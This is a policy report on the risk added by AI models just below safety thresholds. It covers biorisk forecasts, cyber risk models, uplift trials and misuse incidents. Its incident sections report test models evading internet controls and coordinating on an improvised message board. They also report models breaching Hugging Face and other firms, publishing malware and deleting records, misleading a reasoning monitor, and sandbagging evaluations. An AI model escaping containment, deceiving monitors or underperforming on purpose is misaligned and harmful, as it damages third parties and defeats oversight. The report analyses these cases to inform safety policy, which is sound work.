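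Subject experts tend to give higher risk estimates than generalists. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, found after a forecasting tournament that superforecasters generally saw less risk of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The groups came closest on catastrophes from natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. Unlike deliberate epidemics, natural pandemics have a long history that both groups can consult.

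Past terrorism is little help in estimating the risk. Righetti cites a count in which biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. The low toll could be evidence that such attacks are very hard or that few people want to make them, but it is also what we would expect if the risk were low but real. If the risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of seeing none in 50 years is 86%. At 1.5% a year, it is still 47%. Experts also disagree about how many such epidemics have already happened, since some suspect that a laboratory accident started the 1977 influenza pandemic.

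Better tests of AI would not settle the argument. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' concerns that biological data are uncertain and vary between environments, and that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by doing. Both problems make it hard to establish how much AI improves people's abilities, and even harder to establish how much it changes the chance of an epidemic.

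Parry and colleagues found that forecasts moved closer together after participants learned the trial's results and saw one another's answers. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Participants may have learned something about the risk, but people also move towards a group's view when they see it, and the study can't separate the two effects.

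### A rough range for biology

Subtracting each baseline from the estimate at a given capability level shows how much risk a model just below that level might add. The last column would be the gap risk for a developer that set its threshold at that level.

| Estimate | Capability just below which the model falls | Added annual chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation from Righetti's inputs | Doubles PhDs' laboratory success but does not help novices | 0.1 |
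| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices complete three laboratory tasks | 0.4 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Righetti's threshold | 0.5 |
| Righetti | Righetti's threshold | 0.9 |
| Parry and colleagues | 50% of novices complete three laboratory tasks | 1.0 |
| Williams and colleagues | Matches a top team on the virology test | 1.2 |

The central estimates therefore support a range of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points a year, but the real uncertainty is much wider. The gap risk could be near zero if the baseline is very low, or above 10 percentage points at the top of Righetti's range. The estimates also aren't independent, because Righetti helped write the Williams study and used its survey to choose some of the inputs.

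No company has said where its biology threshold lies on any of these scales. "Significantly help" could mean that an extra 5% or an extra 30% of novices succeed. A company with a strict threshold would be near the bottom of the range or below it.

The range also applies to a world in which AI in general has reached a given level, not to the effect of releasing one more model. If several models with the same abilities are already available, another adds less risk. Righetti's figures also leave out baseline protections such as refusals, so the gap risk from a single model with secure weights is probably lower.

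### Cyberattacks

Cyber risk has a very different baseline because criminals already attack companies every day, at an estimated cost of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A model that raised those losses by 1% would do billions of dollars of damage without causing any obvious catastrophe. Capability thresholds in cybersecurity mostly concern far more serious attacks, so models below them could cause much of this harm.

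*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built for SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. The models cover attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attempted attacks per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from a successful attack to get an expected yearly loss.

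One model covers a criminal group that holds a small or medium-sized company to ransom. After the group finds a company with a vulnerable website, it has to break in, run its own code, gain greater access, explore the network, spread through it, collect data, stay in contact with its software and copy the data out. The researchers' most likely values for the success rates of these steps without AI range from 50% to 90%. Multiplied together, they give the group about an 8% chance of completing all the steps. If AI raised the success rate for running code from 50% to 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 14%.

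The researchers compared three levels of AI: little or no use of it, the best models available in late 2025, and a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. In seven of the nine risk models, estimated losses were higher with the AI of 2025 than with little or no AI, so AI was adding to the estimated risk well before it could solve the hardest tasks. Estimated losses rose again with the hypothetical model.

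How steeply the losses rose depended heavily on who made the estimates. The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom worked on the ransomware risk model for small companies. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight risk models. On the risk model that both groups assessed, they gave similar probabilities for each step of the attack, but the language models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large under the human experts' estimates as under the language models'.

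In the two exceptions, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers used AI. The reason given in the language models' output was that the tools of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop came from the estimation method, because the models also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower ones, which removed some of the very large losses that had been raising the average.

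These results don't support a range for gap risk in cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They defined their levels of AI by benchmark tasks that don't correspond to any company's threshold, assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to AI, and didn't model how defenders would respond. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so even the success rates without AI are partly guesswork.

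The three levels are also far apart. The language models' explanations of their estimates for attacks on large infrastructure described the AI of 2025 as unable to give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, and predicted that a model that could solve every benchmark task would succeed at real ones. If such a bottleneck exists, most of the increase might come in a short stretch between the two levels, as in the ten-step attack. Models have since advanced a long way, but the study has no estimates between those levels to show where the rise begins.

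## Controlled trials of models near a threshold

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers divide participants into groups, ideally at random. One group gets a model and the internet, and a control group gets only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders compare the results. If the control group scores 25% on average and the model group scores 50%, the uplift is 2×.

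These trials are more direct evidence of gap risk than expert forecasts are, because they can show that a model released without new safeguards helps people plan an attack. However, it is hard to estimate how much risk a better score represents.

Few developers have published results from controlled trials. By July 2025, only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, had reported a trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Most of the published trials concern biology. To assess cyberattack risk, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 solve hacking challenges on its own, which shows what the model can do but not how much it helps a human attacker.

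Trials before 2025 found little evidence of uplift from AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that in a 2023 experiment, people who used AI did not write significantly better attack plans than people who used only the internet. A 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts also found no significant uplift. That year, Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI.

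### Novices' plans, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4

In early 2025, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7, one with its own employees and one with outside contractors. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The groups given model access used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic then ran a similar trial for its next two models, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

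| Model | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | Uplift | Where Anthropic placed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 (contractors) | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 2.1× | Below ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 3.7 (employees) | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 2.1× | Below ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× | Below ASL-3 |
| Opus 4 | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× | Could not rule out ASL-3 |

Sonnet 3.7 roughly doubled people's scores, but Anthropic still judged it "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold, mainly because every plan contained at least one critical error that would have made it fail. Other tests were less reassuring. Sonnet 3.7's score of 69.7% on a set of automated virology tasks was inconclusive, because only a score below 50% would have ruled out ASL-3 and only one above 80% would have pointed towards it.

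Anthropic also published the closest thing this field has to a numerical risk tolerance. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8× in a realistic trial would keep risk acceptable, while 5× or more would add significant risk. As a precaution, Anthropic applied similar limits to written plans, because planning an attack is easier than carrying it out.

No model could have reached an uplift of 5× in these trials, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have given only 4×. Anthropic also had a second cutoff that a model could reach, an average score of 80%, or an uplift of about 3.2×.

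Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below even the 2.8× limit. Anthropic considered this too close to rule out ASL-3, and Deloitte's experts had also found that the model substantially increased risk in parts of the process. In practice, Anthropic was stricter than its own limit, since it released models with an uplift of 1.7× to 2.1× under ASL-2 safeguards but not one with 2.5×.

These figures are less precise than they look. When Deloitte updated its grading rubric, Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell from 2.1× to 1.53×. That drop is more than twice the difference between the new figure and Sonnet 4's 1.70×. The version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic tested was also an early one, probably less capable than the one it released.

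Anthropic therefore knowingly released models that helped novices write better plans. The trials don't show how much this raised the chance of an attack. A plan that scores 50% isn't half as likely to work as a perfect one. If every plan contains a fatal error, people would fail with or without AI unless they fixed their mistakes.

### Biologists' protocols, from Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic has run a harder trial on more of its models. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise try to write a complete laboratory protocol for recreating a difficult virus. Graders check 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

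The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation. It uses the same reasoning we applied to the ten-step attack and assumes the 18 critical errors are independent and equally likely.

| Model | Uplift in score | Average critical errors, out of 18 | Implied chance of an error-free protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32× | 9.6 | 1 in 850,000 |
| Opus 4 | 1.82× | 8.4 | 1 in 76,000 |
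| Opus 4.5 | 1.97× | 5.8 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6 | not given | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mythos Preview | not given | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |

Real errors are not independent, since a careful biologist will avoid many of them at once and some steps are hard for everyone, so the chances in the last column could be far too high or too low. But they show how a fairly steady fall in errors could hide a very steep rise in the chance of getting everything right.

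For Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that an uplift above 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, would be an important sign of growing capability. The model's uplift was 1.97×, just under the 2× mark. Its users averaged 66.8%, about one percentage point short of twice the control group's score. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 ASL-3 safeguards and judged that it did not need the next level's safeguards.

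Mythos Preview was the next model to approach the threshold, in April 2026, and by then Anthropic had changed the standard. The model's users averaged 4.3 critical errors, which would have met the standard set for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic now counted a result as notable only if the average was below 1.8. In the illustrative calculation, a model just short of the old standard would give an error-free protocol about once in 180 attempts, and one just short of the new standard about once in seven.

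Anthropic had reasons for the change. It had warned that the old standard was very conservative, because a single critical error would probably ruin a protocol. It had also started using this trial to test whether a model could help with known weapons, and Mythos Preview already had safeguards against that. The change therefore didn't exempt the model from safeguards it would otherwise have needed. But it shows that a developer can raise the standard for a worrying result as its models get close to meeting it.

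To test Mythos Preview against its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic gave ten PhD biologists up to 16 hours with the model to develop a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model. Most thought it would save an expert meaningful time, but none likened it to a world-leading expert. Anthropic placed the model below the threshold.

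Two months later, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below that threshold but "near the border" of it. In an exercise on a beneficial problem in plant disease, teams of general biologists did better overall than teams of plant disease specialists. Graders estimated that two people had produced 40 to 95 working days' worth of output in two days. This suggested that the model could sometimes replace a leading specialist, which is close to how Anthropic defines the threshold.

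Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold because it rarely came up with truly new approaches and often carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. The company described the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, "but higher than for any previous model". Developers rarely acknowledge gap risk so plainly. The public version had ASL-3 protections, so this was the risk that remained with those protections in place, in a model that had not triggered the next set.

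### Whether uplift jumps at the threshold

In the novice trials, uplift was 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7 (using the updated rubric), 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The widest gap is at the ASL-3 line, but this may reflect how Anthropic placed the line. It decided where each model belonged after seeing the results, and would naturally draw a line through the widest gap. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the uncertainty ranges for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 overlap slightly.

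The biologists' results show no such jump. The average number of critical errors fell by 1.2 from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, the step that triggered ASL-3 safeguards. It fell by more than twice as much from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but Anthropic did not move to a higher safeguard level. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5, though this may be chance because only about ten people used each model.

Differences between the trials also make the trend hard to measure. Groups in the Opus 4 trial had two days, those in the Opus 4.5 trial had four, and later groups had three. The extra time also helped the control group, so although Opus 4.5's users scored 17 percentage points higher than Opus 4's users, its uplift was only a little higher. The control group for Mythos Preview had just six people.

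Overall, these trials fit a gradual rise in risk better than a sudden one at the threshold. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey also expected risk to grow steadily as more novices succeeded with AI.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Even an excellent plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. This was the trial whose results Parry and colleagues' forecasters had tried to predict. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that model the production of a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

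Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it.

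The top of that range is just under the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable in a realistic trial. Participants could switch between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the trial suggests that Anthropic was cautious about Opus 4, at least by its own limit, but it can't show how the two models differ.

AI of the same generation helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison.

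In tests for the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI tested this in a real laboratory. The finding is compatible with the result from Hong and colleagues, because a novice may be able to write a protocol that works for an expert without being able to follow it.

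Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when a model is wrong or don't know what to ask next. Models frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

There is still little evidence from laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with OpenAI's o1 that was too small to give a statistically significant result. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are more than a year old, so its finding is weak evidence of how a novice would do with Mythos 5, which could be much better at spotting a beginner's mistakes.

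A larger sample reduces chance error, but an average across weapon types can still hide a problem with one of them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a randomised trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 67 experts and 527 teams playing attackers. Uplift was below the study's threshold overall, but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biological weapons, the focus of most other trials, caused the least concern.

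### How participants differ from attackers

Trials may underestimate what a capable attacker could do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Anthropic found something similar with Mythos Preview, which averaged 4.0 critical errors per protocol when working alone with extra tools, compared with 4.3 for biologists who used it. Its protocols matched or beat those of at least half the biologists.

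Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A determined attacker might practise for months, get help from others and keep working on a failed step for much longer than a paid volunteer would. But participants who used AI more were not more likely to succeed at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

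In other ways, the trials make the work easier than it would be in a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants attempted the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and did not have to hide their work from suppliers or the police. An attacker would face all of these difficulties, and AI might help with some of them, so the uplift for a whole attack could be higher or lower than for the laboratory tasks.

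Uplift also depends on who uses the model. Most of the trials test either complete novices or biologists writing protocols, and a model that barely helps a novice in the laboratory could save a trained biologist weeks. In Righetti's risk model, biology PhDs account for most of the risk before AI crosses the threshold. A laboratory trial with biology PhDs would therefore reveal more about gap risk than another with novices.

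### Results with safeguards on

Anthropic removes safeguards for these trials, so the results overstate the help an ordinary user could get. In a trial with 24 novices, Anthropic found that a model without safeguards significantly improved their plans, but one with safeguards gave them no significant advantage over the internet, even when they had a way to get around its refusals.

However, that trial tested a model with the stronger safeguards that Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3. Models below the threshold relied mainly on refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged that publicly known jailbreaks could bypass most AI models' refusals. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so an attacker might not get its full ability. Even so, the results without safeguards are probably a better guide to how much Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4 could have helped a determined attacker than to how much Opus 4 could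 have.

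## Harm and near misses involving models below a threshold

Incident reports describe what people and models have actually done, mostly to computer systems, while controlled trials show what a model could help someone do. An incident is evidence of gap risk only if the model was below a threshold for that kind of harm, which is often hard to establish.

### Crime and espionage with Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic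 estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions.

Claude Code can run on several models, which had different safeguards in mid-2025, with Opus 4 on ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 on ASL-2. But the extra ASL-3 protections against misuse covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time treated cyberattacks as something to investigate and set no formal threshold for them. Claude models were therefore not technically below a cyber threshold, but they were safeguarded as if they were. Attackers faced refusal training, usage rules and monitoring, which let Anthropic find and ban their accounts after the attacks had begun.

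There was no higher set of cyber safeguards to compare, so we can only guess what effect one would have had. Real-time classifiers like those for biology would probably have interrupted the extortion, because it is hard to pass off a ransom note as legitimate work. The spies would have been harder to stop because they claimed to work for a security company and split their attacks into tasks that looked harmless individually, so a classifier would have had to connect many requests. Limiting advanced hacking help to vetted users, as OpenAI later planned for Astra, might have worked better.

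The victims suffered real harm, but it was far from catastrophic. Seventeen ransoms of $500,000 would total $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe in California's law.

### Attacks with open models

Attackers can use models without signing up for the developer's own service, by running open models, whose weights anyone can download, or by buying illicitly resold access to closed ones.

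Outsiders can't count an attack as harm below a threshold unless they know which model the attacker used and how its developer had rated it. The safeguards that thresholds trigger also protect less when a model's weights are public. A company can check the identity of people who use its own service and block resold accounts, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer avoids the company's classifiers and can train the model to stop refusing. The main safeguard against this is not publishing the weights.

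### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym, but nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared discoveries through an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

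Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and the breach did not improve the models' test scores. The breach was serious, but it fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

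OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, two days before the models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It judged Sol to be below Critical because, in tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself.

However, an internal research model played a larger part than Sol. OpenAI (2026) described it as even more capable than Sol and never meant for release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rating for it. In September OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it cannot have given the research model that rating before then.

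OpenAI's 2025 framework required security controls for a model with High capability in cybersecurity, along with protection against misuse before external release and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. The general requirement for safeguards during development applied only to models with Critical capability, so a High model had much less protection in a test run than in public use.

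Some outsiders thought the models had already reached Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted experts who pointed out that the models had worked without human direction and combined several previously unknown flaws. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the definition of Critical was open to dispute because it requires attacks "of all severity levels". The other way to reach Critical, a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, is closer to what happened, if Hugging Face counts as well protected. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

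Johnson also argued that OpenAI should already have had misalignment safeguards at the High threshold. OpenAI had said in February that these safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. The models that attacked Hugging Face had operated independently for days.

How much of the breach counts as gap risk depends on who is right about the research model's capability level and OpenAI's compliance. If the model was below Critical and OpenAI had met its commitments for High, the rules allowed the conditions that led to the breach. If the model was above Critical, OpenAI had failed to notice that it had crossed the threshold. If misalignment safeguards were already due, OpenAI had broken its own rules.

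### Whether the next safeguards would have stopped it

A Critical rating would probably have prevented the breach by halting the model's development, but a less drastic measure may have been enough. OpenAI already had strong protections for its public models and had left them off during the tests, which were meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

After the breach, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. These results may be optimistic because they come from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

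A security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. The monitoring would have been more useful with a clear rule for when to pause a test.

Changing the test might also have helped. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their message board during the incident. Models stuck on apparently impossible tasks kept trying riskier approaches. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task seems broken.

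OpenAI has since narrowed the gap in its rules. In August, it said it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, which is below Critical. A developer can therefore apply some safeguards at a lower capability level without lowering the threshold.

A lower threshold wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a more capable model can be less prone to misbehave. OpenAI reports that in a later test that tempted models to attack nearby systems, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its production safeguards, while the more capable Astra never did. Tiers based only on capability would place Astra above Sol and would not reflect this difference.

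### Breaches in other companies' tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic said that Claude had been told it had no internet access in the tests, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to reach a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records.

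The other two incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. All four models are hard to place relative to cyber capability thresholds, so their incidents are not clear cases of harm below a threshold. The same is true of the Meta model described in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

All four models in Anthropic's investigation ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor as well. As in OpenAI's case, the most useful safeguards already existed but were not applied to the tests.

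### Would small harms give enough warning?

A wide gap below a threshold is less worrying if small incidents reliably come before large ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably see small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs. A developer that controls access to its model can then withdraw it. On this view, the stakes below a threshold are fairly low because developers can learn from minor harm before anyone causes a disaster.

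The Claude misuse cases partly support this. Anthropic noticed both campaigns, banned the accounts and published what it had learned while the damage was still limited. But the extortion had already reached 17 organisations, and Anthropic could investigate only because the attackers were using its service. With an open model, the developer can't see the misuse or take the model back.

OpenAI had a warning before the Hugging Face breach but missed its importance. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team saw models using the message board and reaching the internet. The staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the models were back online.

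At Anthropic, the larger incident came to light first. The early version of Opus 4.6 had entered real systems in January, but the company discovered this only in August, after the Hugging Face breach prompted its review. Nor could victims be relied on to raise the alarm. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage and hacked 3*.

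After the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI shut down the research model, paused some training and tightened its controls. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The breach therefore served as an early warning of something worse, although OpenAI had missed the earlier signs of the breach itself.

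In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an outside investigator called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last. Future warnings may be harder to see because a more capable model could leave fewer traces, and OpenAI's experiments have already shown that Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without being caught.

The argument is weakest for biology. Hackers attack constantly, and many of their attempts leave records that defenders can study. A person who fails to grow a virus at home may leave no sign that anyone would connect to an AI model. Someone who released a virus that spreads between people would not control the size of the outbreak, so even the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

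### Counting incidents

Models have caused some harm without crossing the next threshold, but the known incidents aren't enough to calculate how often this happens. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how often agents did comparable work without trouble. A rise in reports could mean that models are becoming more dangerous, that more people are using them or that companies are looking harder. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, which would make the rate easier to estimate.

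Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the number of runs it covered. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. This isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has internet access, because the review covered runs where Claude could have had access, and Anthropic hasn't shown that it did in all of them. The first search also missed the transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious. None of these figures measures how often criminals succeed when they use Claude.

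Misuse reports also rarely show what the attackers would have achieved without AI, so it is usually unclear how much of an attack's damage the model added.

Researchers could use near misses to estimate the risk of catastrophe if they knew how often such incidents become disasters. Suppose six breaches like those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta happen each year. The annual risk is about 0.6% if each breach has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, but only 0.006% if the chance is one in 100,000. The incidents so far are compatible with both estimates.

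### What three years without a catastrophe can show

Anthropic published the first policy with AI Safety Levels in September 2023, and no AI-enabled catastrophe on the scale these policies describe has occurred since. This record is too short to show that the annual risk is low. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, which is about 3/T. Three years without a catastrophe therefore exclude only rates above roughly one a year.

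| True annual rate | Chance of three clean years | Clean years needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 74% | 30 |
| 1% | 97% | 300 |
| 0.16% (first peak in the worked example) | 99.5% | 1,900 |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 30,000 |

Someone who thought annual risks of 1% and 0.01% equally likely would learn very little from three years without an incident. Their confidence in the lower figure would rise from 50% to 50.7%.

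Combining companies' records doesn't narrow the range of possible risk much. Even if nine companies had each used a capability ladder for three years without a catastrophe, the 27 company-years would rule out only catastrophe rates above about 11% a year per company. That calculation also assumes that the companies' risks are equal and independent, but their models share many weaknesses and attackers can move from one model to another.

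The calculation also gives the clean record too much weight, because it treats every year as equally informative. Most of that record comes from models much weaker than those of late 2026. In the worked example, more than half of the risk over two years falls in the last six months, so a developer could get through the first 18 months without harm and still face most of the risk.

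## The risk tolerance that the gap implies

Developers have not said how much risk they will accept, but a safeguard ladder implies a tolerance equal to its highest peak of risk. An outsider can estimate this tolerance by translating the wording of the next threshold into a yearly chance of harm and allowing for the safeguards already in place, then compare the result with limits from other industries.

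Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did most of this calculation in March 2024 for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3 in Anthropic's policy.

### From "primary source of risk" to 1% a year

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but it had suggested that for misuse the level might begin when AI models "have become the primary source of risk in a major area", such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would add as much risk as already existed without it. Their baseline was a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who put the yearly chance of a biological weapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people above 1%. On this reading, AI could add almost another percentage point to that yearly chance before ASL-4 began.

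Regulators in other industries often limit "societal risk", the chance that a single event kills many people. A 2016 survey found that their limits for an event killing at least 1,000 people ranged from a one in 10,000 chance per year to one in 10 billion. Anthropic's tentative threshold was about 100 times the most lenient of these limits and 100 million times the strictest.

That comparison overstates what Anthropic accepts today. The wording was provisional, and Anthropic has since replaced it with a threshold based on whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, which is harder to convert into a probability. The 1% is also inherent risk, whereas a model approaching ASL-4 would already have ASL-3 safeguards. Those safeguards would have to remove 99% of the risk to meet the most lenient limit. If they removed 90%, the remaining risk would be 0.1% a year, ten times that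 limit.

The figure also depends on the baseline, about which experts disagree by a factor of 200 or more. Anderson-Samways and colleagues object to relative thresholds partly because a company could choose whichever baseline suits it. The baseline can also change. If progress in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before the stronger safeguards applied. If better public health measures lowered the baseline, a model could cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous.

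They recommend measuring the absolute risk that AI adds, and give the example of a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe. That increase equals the most lenient societal limit, one in 10,000.

### What other industries accept

The limits in this table come from Koessler and colleagues, apart from the Czech one, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite.

| Field | What the limit covers | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
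|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | An event killing 1,000 people, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An event killing 1,000 people, per year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Hazardous facilities, Czech Republic | An event killing 1,000 or more people, per year | 1 in 10 billion | not given |
| Nuclear power, UK | The death of a member of the public, per plant per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
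| Aviation, US | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing, per flight-hour | 1 in 1 billion | not given |

The limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of a million, so there is no single standard that AI developers are failing to meet. Both extremes have critics. The UK's Health and Safety Executive introduced the limit of one in 10,000 in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, although the International Maritime Organization still uses the old figure for some purposes. The Czech limit may be too strict for many facilities to meet.

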